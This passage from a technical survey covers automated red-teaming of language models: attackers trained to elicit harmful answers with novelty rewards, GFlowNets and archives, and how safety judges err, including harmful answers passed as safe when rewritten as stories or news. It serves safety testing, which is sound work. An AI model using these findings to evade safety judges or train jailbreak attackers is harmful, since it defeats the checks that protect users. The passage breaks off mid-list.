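Finally, the *target model's response* can vary, which corresponds most closely to the robot's final position. Shelar and Desell compare responses by eight scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, and give this comparison 30% of the weight in their overall distance. Measuring distance this way brings a judge back into the search, because two responses that the classifier scores alike count as the same.

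None of these measures identifies failure modes. Suppose a chatbot tends to accept false premises, as the one in the 2022 experiments did. One user asks how much seawater to drink for a fever, and another asks which form to use for a tax refund that doesn't exist. The questions share few words and are far apart in embedding and topic, but they expose the same weakness. Suppose two other users ask for the safe dose of the same medicine, one for a 40-pound child and the other for a 40-year-old. In the first case the chatbot reads pounds as kilograms, and in the second it fails to ask about other medicines. These questions are nearly identical by every measure, but they expose two unrelated failure modes.

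Clustering the failures does not remove this difficulty. Perez and colleagues sorted their failures into 100 clusters, but they chose that number beforehand, so it doesn't estimate how many failure modes there were. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) pools the failures from all the methods it compares before clustering them. This lets it compare the methods on the same set of clusters, but distance still determines which failures count as the same one.

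### Half a million unguided questions

The simplest search uses neither a judge nor a reward for novelty. In a run of half a million questions by Perez and colleagues, the attacker just continued a list of questions to ask someone. A classifier afterwards flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%. An attacker with 7 billion parameters instead of 280 billion drew flagged replies 4.3% of the time and wrote questions with more varied wording. Nobody checked all the flagged replies by hand, and the classifier was about 84.5% accurate on its own test data, so an unknown share of the 18,444 are false alarms.

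Because no harm score had shaped the questions, Perez and colleagues could reuse the replies to look for a different harm. They searched the half million replies for passages copied from the training data and found them in 1,709, about one in 290. In 821 of these, the copied words appeared only once in the training data. Questions from an attacker trained to provoke offensive replies would have been far less suitable for this search.

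Even without guidance, the questions were unevenly spread. They were mostly about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, as one would expect from the instruction. To find leaked contact details, Perez and colleagues had to change the instruction and sample another 100,000 questions for each type of detail. The replies contained 3,206 phone numbers but only one home address, which was apparently invented. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid addresses. That is reasonable for questions like those the attacker wrote, but much less certain for others.

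### Labels first, judge afterwards

Perez and colleagues already had a classifier for offensive language. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked how to red-team a model without one. They argue that red-teaming with a good existing classifier adds little, because a developer can use that classifier to filter the model's outputs. Their method has three steps.

1. *Explore*: sample many outputs from the target model, embed them, group the embeddings into clusters and draw equally from each cluster, so that common kinds of output don't crowd out rare ones.
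2. *Establish*: have people read and label these outputs, then train a judge on the labels.
3. *Exploit*: train an attacker by reinforcement learning, with the new judge's score as the reward plus a bonus for prompts that differ from others in the same batch.

The first two steps need no judge, and the third is an ordinary steered search.

In their first experiment, a trial run, Casper and colleagues used an existing toxicity classifier in place of the human labellers. They sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, a small model from 2019, and the classifier marked fewer than 1% as toxic. After training, the attacker's prompts drew toxic text 31% of the time, according to the same classifier. Without the bonus for variety, the attacker ended up repeating a couple of words and drew no toxic text.

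The second experiment used human labelers. The target was a version of GPT-3, and the harm was stating things that are false by common knowledge. Two contractors labeled each of 20,000 statements. They marked 60% true, 22% false and 18% "neither", a category Casper and colleagues had added after seeing how many statements were vague, obscure or matters of opinion. The two labelers agreed on only 60.5% of statements, and on 11.7% one chose true and the other false.

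To see whether this effort was worthwhile, Casper and colleagues trained two more judges, one on an existing dataset of true and false claims and one on ChatGPT's labels for the same 20,000 statements. They then trained attackers against all three judges.

| Source of the judge's labels | Share the judge called false before the attack | After the attack | What the new outputs looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
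| People, on the target model's own text | 30% | 74% | Political claims, some resembling misinformation |
| An existing dataset | 61% | 95% | No apparent tendency to be false; often violent or abusive |
| ChatGPT, on the target model's own text | 17% | 76% | No apparent tendency to be false; abusive text or code-like nonsense |

The judge's figures alone would suggest that all three attacks worked, but the largest rise came from one that failed. Only reading the outputs revealed the difference. This is strong evidence against using the judge that steers a search to measure the search's success, but weaker evidence that the human-labelled judge succeeded. In validation, that judge correctly labelled only 44% of false statements and 19% of "neither" statements. Casper and colleagues don't report a human count of false statements among the attacker's final outputs, and several of their printed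 examples are broken sentences that a person might well have labelled "neither".

The exploration was also less open-ended than the title suggests. Casper and colleagues decided in advance to look for falsehoods, prompted the model for interesting facts, and discarded the 15% of outputs least like factual claims. They list as future work a search that starts without a specific failure in mind.

Most of the more recent methods above do not follow this order of work. *T-MAP*, Shelar and Desell, and *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* all start with a ready-made judge. Yoon and Feldt (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, come somewhat closer. They adapt a software testing technique that selects inputs far from those already tried, measured by string differences, and their version also uses the labels given to earlier tests. It found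 failures with fewer tests and produced more varied outputs. However, they were testing applications for ordinary errors, and labelling tests during the search is not the same as discovering a new category of harm.

### What the labels cost

Casper and colleagues paid labelers at least $20 an hour. At thirty seconds a label, their 40,000 labels would take 333 hours and cost about $6,700. The labels yielded roughly 4,400 examples of false statements, because more than a fifth of the sample was false.

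Rare failures cost far more to find. Suppose that one in 10,000 varied inputs reaches a certain failure mode. A search of 100,000 attempts then yields about 10 instances, usually between 4 and 17. Nobody knows in advance which outputs these are, so all 100,000 need labels. At the same speed and wage, labelling each output once takes 833 hours and costs about $16,700, or nearly $1,700 per instance. Ten examples are also very few for training a judge, and a labeller who sees one about every 80 hours may not notice that they share a failure mode.

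Labelling a random sample of 5,000 outputs saves money, but the chance of including even one of the ten failures is only about 40%. Sampling equally from clusters can do much better if the ten form a cluster of their own, but not if they are scattered among thousands of harmless outputs on similar topics, which the dosage example shows can easily happen. A ready-made judge could reduce the number of outputs to label, but with failures this rare, most of its flags would probably be false, and it would discard any kind of failure it cannot detect.

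Both experiments in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* avoided this problem because the failures they looked for were common. In the first, the 80,000 sentences could have included several hundred toxic ones, and a program did the labelling. The experiments therefore show that people can define a harm after exploring, but not whether this is practical for a harm that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

### When novelty is too easy

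The last row of the maze table supports a more basic objection. With two outer walls removed, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5% of runs. Language is also unbounded, so an attacker can produce endless new inputs by stringing together random words. Each would count as novel without revealing anything about the target model.

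Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to work where the task limits what can happen. A walking robot can move in only so many ways, and many different control programs produce the same movement. Measuring novelty on the target model's responses gives some of this benefit, since a thousand differently worded requests that all get the same refusal count as one behaviour. But harmless answers can also differ without limit, so the search could continue indefinitely just by getting a chatbot to discuss a new subject each time.

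The usual remedy is to count novelty only among inputs that somebody might plausibly send. Lehman and Stanley suggest similar *minimal criteria*, which an attempt must meet before its novelty counts. Perez and colleagues did something similar when they sampled from a language model trained on human text and kept only outputs that contained a question. Their unguided questions were well formed, so an ordinary user might encounter the failures they exposed. Rewarding variety during training makes it harder to keep prompts plausible. Prompts from the attackers in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* contained repeated and garbled words even with the diversity bonus, and Casper and colleagues call producing harmful prompts that are both fluent and highly varied an open problem.

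Restricting the search to plausible inputs can miss real attacks, because a hostile user may send the strange inputs that the filter removes. A learned filter can also have blind spots. The restriction is therefore better suited to finding what ordinary users will run into than what a determined adversary could find.

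## Methods that reward both harm and variety

Many methods since 2024 have rewarded the attacker for both harm and novelty, because an attacker rewarded only for harm tends to repeat itself and one rewarded only for novelty can keep eliciting new but harmless answers. The methods combine the two rewards in different ways, which affects how much success the attacker gives up for variety and how much damage the judge's errors do.

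### A bonus for novelty

The simplest combination is a sum. Hong and colleagues trained an attacker this way in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, write its reward in roughly this form:

reward(x) = a·harm − b·log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − c·log π(x) − d·gibberish + e·novelty of meaning + f·novelty of wording

The letters a to f are fixed weights. "Harm" is the steering judge's score, and the next term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The third term is larger for inputs that the attacker rarely writes. A second classifier detects gibberish. The two novelty terms compare the input with the attacker's earlier ones.

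Suppose again that inputs of kind A score 0.9 for harm and inputs of kind B score 0.8. An attacker that has written many A inputs gets only a small novelty bonus for another. If B's bonus is 0.3 higher, B earns more in total, and the attacker shifts towards B until it becomes familiar too. But a completely harmless input also earns more than A if its bonus is more than 0.9 higher. The weights on harm and novelty determine how much extra novelty makes up for less harm, and the tester has to guess good weights in advance.

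The novelty terms don't depend on the judge, so an attacker still gets some reward for a novel input whose harm the judge misses. It gets more for an equally novel input whose harm the judge detects, so it will generate fewer of the inputs the judge misses. A novel input that the judge wrongly flags as harmful gets the full reward.

Another problem is that the method measures novelty of meaning by average similarity to the whole history. Suppose the history holds 100,000 attempts and the attacker finds an input unrelated to any of them. After 1,000 repetitions, the input's average similarity to the history is still only about 0.01, so repeating it barely reduces the novelty bonus. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this in the embeddings of curiosity-trained attackers, which drifted mostly in one direction. They instead compare each input with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. After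 16 repetitions, the average similarity to those neighbours is 1 and the bonus is gone.

### Harm as a threshold

Zhao and colleagues also question whether the attacker should maximise harm at all. An answer that scores 0.96 isn't clearly worse than one that scores 0.83, because judges are imperfect and their scores often express confidence. DiveR-CT therefore requires only that the average harm score reach a chosen level τ, and otherwise rewards variety. The attacker maximises

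average variety + λ · (average harm − τ)

where "variety" covers the remaining terms of the curiosity reward, apart from gibberish, which gets its own threshold. While the attacker falls short of τ, the algorithm raises λ and harm counts for more. Once the attacker exceeds τ, λ falls and variety counts for more.

In practice, λ keeps rising and falling. Zhao and colleagues suspect this helps, because each time the pressure for harm eases, the attacker can move to a new topic before the pressure returns. If λ settled at one value, the attacker would be maximising an ordinary weighted sum, and a threshold would in theory achieve nothing that a well-chosen fixed weight could not.

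In the main DiveR-CT experiment, the attacker and the target were copies of the same GPT-2 model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the same toxicity classifier guided the search and scored its results. The researchers adjusted the curiosity method's harm weight until its success rate roughly matched DiveR-CT's. The table measures the variety of successful attacks by their average distance in meaning and by the Vendi score, which discounts near-duplicates. Higher values on either measure mean more variety.

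| Method | Attack success rate | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and drift penalty only | 88.5% | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, full harm weight | 86.8% | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, lower harm weight | 69.2% | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, lowest harm weight | 44.4% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
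| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.402 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT's attacks were at least as varied at 87% success as the curiosity method's were at 44%. Most of the gain seems to come from the thresholds. A version that used the thresholds but kept the old comparison against the whole history had a Vendi score of 0.117 at about 69% success, close to the full method's 0.123. The target model is very old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

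The threshold also made the attack success rate easier to control. When Zhao and colleagues switched to more robust target models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply because its harm weight was fixed. DiveR-CT compensated by raising λ.

A threshold should reduce the incentive to exploit a judge's quirks, since the attacker gains nothing by raising its average score further above the threshold. But false alarms still count towards that average. To check whether the attacks had exploited the judge, Zhao and colleagues rescored them with a second hate-speech classifier that wasn't used in the search. The attacker trained on harm alone lost much of its apparent success, and DiveR-CT kept more of its success than the curiosity method did at similar success rates. However, the second classifier's name suggests it was built for Danish, so I wouldn't put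 much weight on its scores for English text.

When Meta's Llama Guard 2 replaced the toxicity classifier as the steering judge, DiveR-CT began to find attacks related to cybersecurity. Its reward for variety had not been enough to find them while the judge was unsuited to recognising them. The change of judge does not fully explain the result, because the other methods did not find such attacks even with Llama Guard 2.

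### Sampling in proportion to the score

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each item with probability proportional to its score. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to red-teaming in 2024. If R(x) is the harm score of input x, the attacker should write x with probability

π(x) = R(x)/Z

where Z is the sum of the scores of all possible inputs. An input that scores 0.9 should then appear only 9/8 as often as one that scores 0.8. With the drift-penalty objective and β = 0.02, the same difference gave a factor of 148.

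The usual training method minimises (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))², which is zero when the formula holds. But nobody can add up the scores of all possible inputs, so the attacker has to learn an estimate of Z as it goes, and a bad estimate makes training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove Z by comparing two inputs at a time:

loss(x₁, x₂) = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

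If x₁ scores 0.8 and x₂ scores 0.4, the loss is zero when the attacker writes x₁ twice as often as x₂. If the loss is zero for every pair, then π(x)/R(x) is the same for every input, and since probabilities add up to one, that ratio must be 1/Z.

This proof guarantees variety only if the loss reaches exactly zero. Suppose two failure modes should appear equally often, but the attacker writes the second only once in a million attempts. The loss, averaged over the attacker's own attempts, is only about 0.0004, and the attacker will almost never sample the second mode and so correct the imbalance. Kwon and colleagues draw a third of each batch from a store of earlier high-scoring attempts, which helps the attacker retain modes it has already found but can't supply new ones.

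Proportional sampling is also unusually sensitive to small false alarms. Kwon and colleagues note that a toxicity classifier may give meaningless text harm scores of 0.2 to 0.3. An attacker that maximises its score can ignore such text in favour of real attacks that score 0.9. A GFlowNet's target depends on the total score of each kind of input, and meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones. If a million fluent inputs scored 0.9 and a billion meaningless ones scored 0.25, a perfectly trained attacker would write meaningless text 99.6% of the time. (These counts are invented.)

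The experimental results agree. The table shows the number of distinct successful attacks under four ways of handling meaningless text, counting each cluster of similar attacks as one.

| Treatment of meaningless text | Objective with an estimate of Z | Pairwise objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the score by a reference model's probability for the input | 14 | 20 |
| Reject inputs with a low total probability | 65 | 78 |
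| Reject inputs whose least likely words are too improbable | 67 | 108 |

Better filtering mattered at least as much as the new objective. Kwon and colleagues raised the number of distinct attacks from 108 to 121 by ignoring pairs whose scores differed too little to distinguish from noise, which at their setting meant by less than a factor of about 1.65. They also tried replacing the estimate of Z with an average or median over the batch, which gave 106 and 110 distinct attacks respectively. Comparing pairs is therefore no better in itself than other ways of avoiding the estimate, but it makes the noise filter possible.

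In the main comparison, the attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the target was its instruction-tuned version. Llama Guard 3 8B both steered the search and scored each method's 1,024 attempts.

| Method | Attack success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reward training with a curiosity bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming (an archive method) | 66.1% or 3.7% | 33 |
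| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The paper gives two incompatible success rates for Rainbow Teaming: 66.1% in the main results and 38 successes in 1,024 attempts (3.7%) in an appendix. The lower figure better fits the paper's discussion, which describes the method's success rate as low. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker, and Kwon and colleagues did not retrain it for this target model, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

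Counting distinct attacks over a fixed number of attempts favours methods with high success rates. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded about 75 times, and nearly all of its successes were distinct. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded about 948 times, or about seven times for each distinct attack, and its successful attacks were closer together on average (0.48, against 0.80 for Jailbreak-R1). Stable-GFlowNet found more distinct attacks in the same number of attempts, but a tester who could make many more attempts might get more variety from Jailbreak-R1.

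Two further checks support Stable-GFlowNet. When ShieldGemma-9B, which was not used to guide the search, rescored the attacks, the success rate was 93.6% and 107 distinct attacks remained. Kwon and colleagues also trained the target model to refuse one method's attacks and then attacked it with another. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% of the time against the model trained on the earlier GFlowNet's attacks, whereas the earlier GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time against the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. This second check is better evidence of useful variety than a count of clusters, because it tests whether fixing the failures one method finds leaves others open.

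### An archive with a place for every kind

The methods so far reward the attacker for variety but let it decide where to look. An *archive* sets aside a place for each kind of attack in advance. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, in which attempts compete only with others of the same kind. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes its use in Rainbow Teaming, which helped developers test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. The archive is a grid with one cell for each combination of a risk category and an attack style, and the search repeats four steps:

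1. Choose a stored attempt as the parent, and a cell to aim for.
2. Have a language model rewrite the parent to suit that cell's category and style.
3. Send the new input to the target model.
4. Have a judge compare the answer with the one already stored for that cell, and keep whichever attempt drew the more harmful answer.

Suppose the cell for fraud and role play holds an attempt that drew a vague but harmful answer. The search takes an attempt about fraud in another style and rewrites it as role play, and the target model gives a more detailed answer. The judge picks the new answer as more harmful, so the new attempt replaces the old one. An attempt about violence couldn't take this cell even if it drew a far more harmful answer, so the attacker can't fill the whole archive with its most effective kind of attack.

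If the judge wrongly ranks a harmless answer above a harmful one, the search deletes a real failure from the archive. The mistake can last, because later attempts have to rank above the harmless answer to replace it, and a real but modest failure may not. Saving every attempt would let someone recover the deleted failure later.

The grid also limits what the search can find. Zhao and colleagues point out that people have to choose its features, write the instructions for the rewriting model and the judge, and supply the initial attacks. If two unrelated failure modes fall in the same cell, the grid keeps only one of them.

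Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine an archive with trained attackers. Their method, QDRT, trains several attackers and assigns each a share of the attack styles. At each step an attacker receives a category c and a style s and writes an input x for that cell. If y is the target model's answer, the attacker's reward is the average of

p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)

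The reward is the product of the judges' probabilities that the exchange belongs to category c, that the input has style s and that the answer is unsafe. For example, an answer judged unsafe with probability r = 0.9 earns a reward of only 0.09 if the probability that the input has the requested style is 0.1, even if the category probability is 1. An attacker therefore can't earn high rewards across different requested styles by always using the same one.

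About half the time, the attackers train on stored attempts instead of new ones. Each cell holds several attempts. When a cell is full, a new attempt replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. From time to time, the algorithm reassigns styles among the attackers, favouring the attacker that produces each style most often.

Wang and colleagues tested QDRT against three target models. The first number in each table entry is the *quality-diversity score*, the sum of the harm scores of all attempts in the archive. The second is the share of archive cells that hold an attempt.

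| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example attacks | 52.2, 60% | 51.9, 69% | 80.0, 73% |
| The same, with a category and style to aim for | 64.0, 75% | 66.3, 83% | 101.1, 82% |
| Ordinary reward training | 64.4, 58% | 68.9, 60% | 80.3, 66% |
| GFlowNet | 89.0, 81% | 73.4, 75% | 97.3, 79% |
| QDRT | 101.3, 97% | 95.2, 99% | 129.6, 97% |

The paper summarises these results as improvements of 22.13% in quality-diversity score and 19.33% in behaviour coverage. Both figures are average differences in points from the GFlowNet. The relative increase in quality-diversity score is about 26%.

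Llama Guard 3 8B supplied the harm scores and risk categories in both training and the final evaluation, and GPT-4.1 identified the styles. QDRT therefore trained on almost exactly the quantity that the evaluation measured, unlike the other reward-trained attackers. Its behaviour coverage is also a weaker measure than the coverage defined earlier, because a cell seems to count if it holds any attempt, even one that drew a harmless answer.

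The second row suggests that some of the gain comes from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. Without any reward training, an attacker given this information filled more cells than the GFlowNet against two of the three target models. Against all three, an attacker with ordinary reward training filled fewer cells than the fine-tuned model it started from.

If the category judge mislabels an attempt, the attempt ends up in the wrong cell, and a category may look explored when no attempt has tested it. A blind spot in the harm judge may be easier to notice in an archive than in other methods. If the judge fails to recognize harm in a whole category, the attackers are still instructed to try it, and its cells keep low scores, where a person can notice them and read the answers. This only works if the blind spot corresponds to particular cells in the grid.

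### Goals first, then attacks

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-Generated Rewards and Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step method in which GPT-4T brainstorms specific goals, such as getting advice on stealing a car, and a separate attacker then learns to achieve each one. The combined reward described earlier includes a rule-based test written for each goal.

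A separate test for each goal stops the attacker from using the same attack for every goal. In the earlier example, if kinds A and B are separate goals and each gets half the attempts, they keep equal shares however small β is. The attacker can still use one strategy for every goal, which is presumably why the reward also includes a bonus for differing from past attacks. A faulty test mostly affects the attacks for its own goal. But if a language model writes hundreds of tests, some are likely to be faulty, and people may not check them all.

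In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used a related design, aiming for an attacker that could pursue goals it had never trained on. For each of 15 training goals, a large Qwen3 model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise a request and a rubric of five yes-or-no questions. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training assignments. They trained the attacker, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for an unreadable one.

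A language model applied the rubric during training. Surprisingly, the target model itself generally worked better in this role than a standard Qwen3-8B judge. For held-out goals, such as eliciting code that imports non-existent packages, Padmakumar and colleagues scored success with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. These detectors mostly match fixed patterns, and the attacker never trained on them in this experiment.

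| Attacker | Success on training goals | Success on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best in validation | 85% | 29.4% |
| Best trained against Qwen3-8B | not stated | 37.8% |

A different kind of judge scored the held-out goals, so the improvement on them can't just reflect the steering judge's mistakes. That improvement is much smaller than on the training goals, and success on some held-out goals peaked before training ended, which suggests that the attacker was overfitting to the training goals. The detectors were also unreliable. Some missed malicious code in languages they did not recognise, and some goals scored zero because the generated assignments no longer matched what the detector tested.

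Reinforcement learning alone did not increase variety. On average, successful attacks from the best of the trained attackers were slightly less varied than those from the untrained one. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also produced more varied successful attacks.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added an equally weighted reward for differing from a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained attacker. With Qwen3-8B as both target model and judge, this slightly reduced success on the training goals but increased it on held-out goals. The successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained attacker's. But with Gemma 3 12B in both roles and three times as many passes through the training data, the attacker collapsed and succeeded very rarely, even on the training goals. They had no explanation for this and lacked the resources for further tests.

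One possible explanation is the way GRPO calculates advantages. A group in which every attempt fails normally gives the attacker no training signal. With a novelty bonus, the attempts still receive different rewards, and GRPO scales even tiny differences up to full size. Such groups would train the attacker only to be different, which could lead it away from attacks that work. The fixed reference set is another possible cause, because an attacker can repeat one unusual input forever without its bonus falling. Neither explanation has experimental support yet.

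The study also compares judges, though less rigorously. In earlier experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on one goal at a time, with a single garak detector as the steering judge. The attacks were simpler, and some exploited the detector. For malicious code, the detector checked only whether the answer contained code, so the attacker learned to make vague requests for a script. With many goals and rubrics, the researchers found no significant examples of such exploitation. But the goals and the attacker's instructions had also changed, so it isn't clear how much the rubrics contributed. Reading samples can also miss subtler exploitation, particularly since the researchers say it takes a security expert to tell how dangerous some answers are.

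### Is the trade-off a law?

*Jailbreak-Zero* has four separate objectives: attack success, variety, the range of risks covered, and how closely the attacks match a desired distribution. It looks for *Pareto-optimal* results, which can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. A tester can move between these results by adjusting the attacker's controls, without retraining it.

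Once an attacker is succeeding as often as it can, adding variety unavoidably lowers its success rate. Suppose a target model has five failure modes, and the best attacks on them succeed 90%, 88%, 85%, 40% and 5% of the time. An attacker that switches from using only the first to dividing its attempts evenly among the first three lowers its success rate by about two percentage points, from 90% to 88%. Dividing them evenly among all five lowers it to 62%. The loss is small when the failure modes are about equally easy to trigger and grows when the additional ones are harder.

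Most of the attackers above were far from that limit. On the same target model, ordinary reward training and Stable-GFlowNet both succeeded about 92% of the time, but reward training found 3 distinct attacks and Stable-GFlowNet found 134. Lowering DiveR-CT's success rate from 87% to 49% raised its Vendi score only from 0.110 to 0.128. Switching from the curiosity method to DiveR-CT at the same success rate raised the score about twice as much. In the NVIDIA study, success and variety rose together across trained attackers. I therefore think that the severe loss of variety in reward-trained attackers comes mostly from how developers design the reward and the training, and that a milder trade-off remains. These comparisons used fairly small target models, so the trade-off may be steeper for models with few easy failures left.

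A judge that misses some harmful answers can also make variety look harder to achieve than it is. If the judge detects only half of the harmful answers from the fourth failure mode above, that mode's measured success rate falls from 40% to 20%. A tester may then abandon that mode as too difficult, even though the target model still fails 40% of the time.

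## How often safety judges are wrong, and on what

The 40% in that example is a true failure rate, which no tester can observe directly. To measure a judge's errors, researchers compare its verdicts with *reference labels*, which usually come from people, and count each disagreement as the judge's mistake. The measured error rate therefore depends on who produced the labels, what standard they applied and which outputs they read.

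### How far people agree

Three people labelled each of the 1,725 pairs of request and answer in the test set for *WildGuard* (2024), an open moderation model. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.72 on whether the target model had refused, 0.55 on whether the request was harmful, and 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful. If, hypothetically, they called a fifth of the answers harmful, chance agreement would be 68%, and a κ of 0.50 would mean that two annotators disagreed on about one answer in six.

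A more detailed standard seems to help annotators agree. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report a κ of 0.80 between two annotators who called an attack successful only if the answer gave specific, usable guidance towards the attacker's goal. But some answers don't fit any yes-or-no standard. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers, and after they settled their disagreements, 108 answers were still labelled "ambiguous/partial". GPT-4o matched 103 of the other 132 labels and Llama Guard matched 102. The sample deliberately included many answers on which judges disagreed, so these figures are worse than a tester would normally see.

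Researchers can't show that a safety judge is more accurate than its reference labels without finding better labels. If the reference labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them 90% of the time and appear wrong the other 10%. A judge that had learned some of the annotators' mistakes might agree 95% of the time and look better, although its true accuracy could be as low as 85%.

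Researchers can improve labels by rechecking the answers on which the judge and the annotators disagree. WildGuard did this with a GPT-4 classifier, and Timm and colleagues did it without showing the annotators the earlier verdicts. This corrects some human mistakes, but it can only raise the measured agreement, because nobody rechecks the answers that the judge and the annotators both got wrong.

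### Two attempts at a better judge

In 2024, two groups tried to replace refusal-phrase matching and loosely worded prompts with something more reliable. Mazeika and colleagues first tuned a prompt for GPT-4 until its verdicts matched human labels on 600 answers. Then, in each of 15 rounds, they had GPT-4 label 10,000 to 15,000 varied answers and trained the HarmBench classifier on the ones where it disagreed with GPT-4. The final classifier agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time, versus 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 70% for refusal-phrase matching. The 93.2% is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers had tuned the GPT-4 prompt on the same 600 answers.

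Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many judges gave credit for any answer that wasn't a refusal. When they tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the target model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was:

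score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

The "refused" rating is either 1 or 0, and the ratings for specificity and convincingness can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is vague (0.25) and only half convincing (0.5) scores 0.375, the average of those two ratings. A small model has also been fine-tuned to imitate these scores.

To test StrongREJECT, five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers from four target models under 17 kinds of attack, and the median rating served as the reference. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

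| Judge | Average bias | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people scored above zero | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

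The two new judges were far better than the older ones. Refusal-phrase matching tended to rank less effective attacks higher, partly because attacks that get past a model's safety training often make its answers less competent, as Souly and colleagues found. Even the best judges made errors two to three times as large on answers that people found at least slightly harmful. Judging by the figures, people gave at least 70% of the answers a score of zero, so easy cases are much of the reason the average error was low.

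### The same content in another style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges respond to an answer's content or its style. The researchers took 100 answers, half of them harmful, from a public dataset in which three people had labelled each answer. A language model then rewrote every answer as a bulleted list, as a formal news report and as a story. A person labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the judges' labels and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had rarely changed whether an answer was harmful.

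The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each judge passed as safe.

| Judge | Original | As a list | As news | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The HarmBench classifier's *false-negative rate*, the share of harmful answers it missed, rose from 12% to 36%. That is a net increase of only 12 misses in 50, but a change that large on the same content is unlikely to be chance. WildGuard's five extra misses are much weaker evidence. Llama Guard missed no more than before but wrongly flagged nine harmless stories, up from six. The change of style affected the judges differently, so a tester couldn't correct for it with a single adjustment. Nobody had designed these rewrites to mislead a judge. When Eiras and colleagues deliberately altered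 outputs to do that, some judges judged every harmful output safe.

### An audit of flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges on the outputs of actual attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored every answer, and people labelled only the 6,642 it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves, and paid labellers who had passed a short test labelled the rest. Both groups rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. In a check of 90 paid assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

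By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the answers StrongREJECT flagged were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. Its precision on these outputs was therefore about 22%, although it had almost no average bias in its original test. (The paper's text swaps the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless.)

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a balanced sample of 2,746 answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The paper names three changes between a judge's original test and its use in red-teaming, which it calls distribution shifts:
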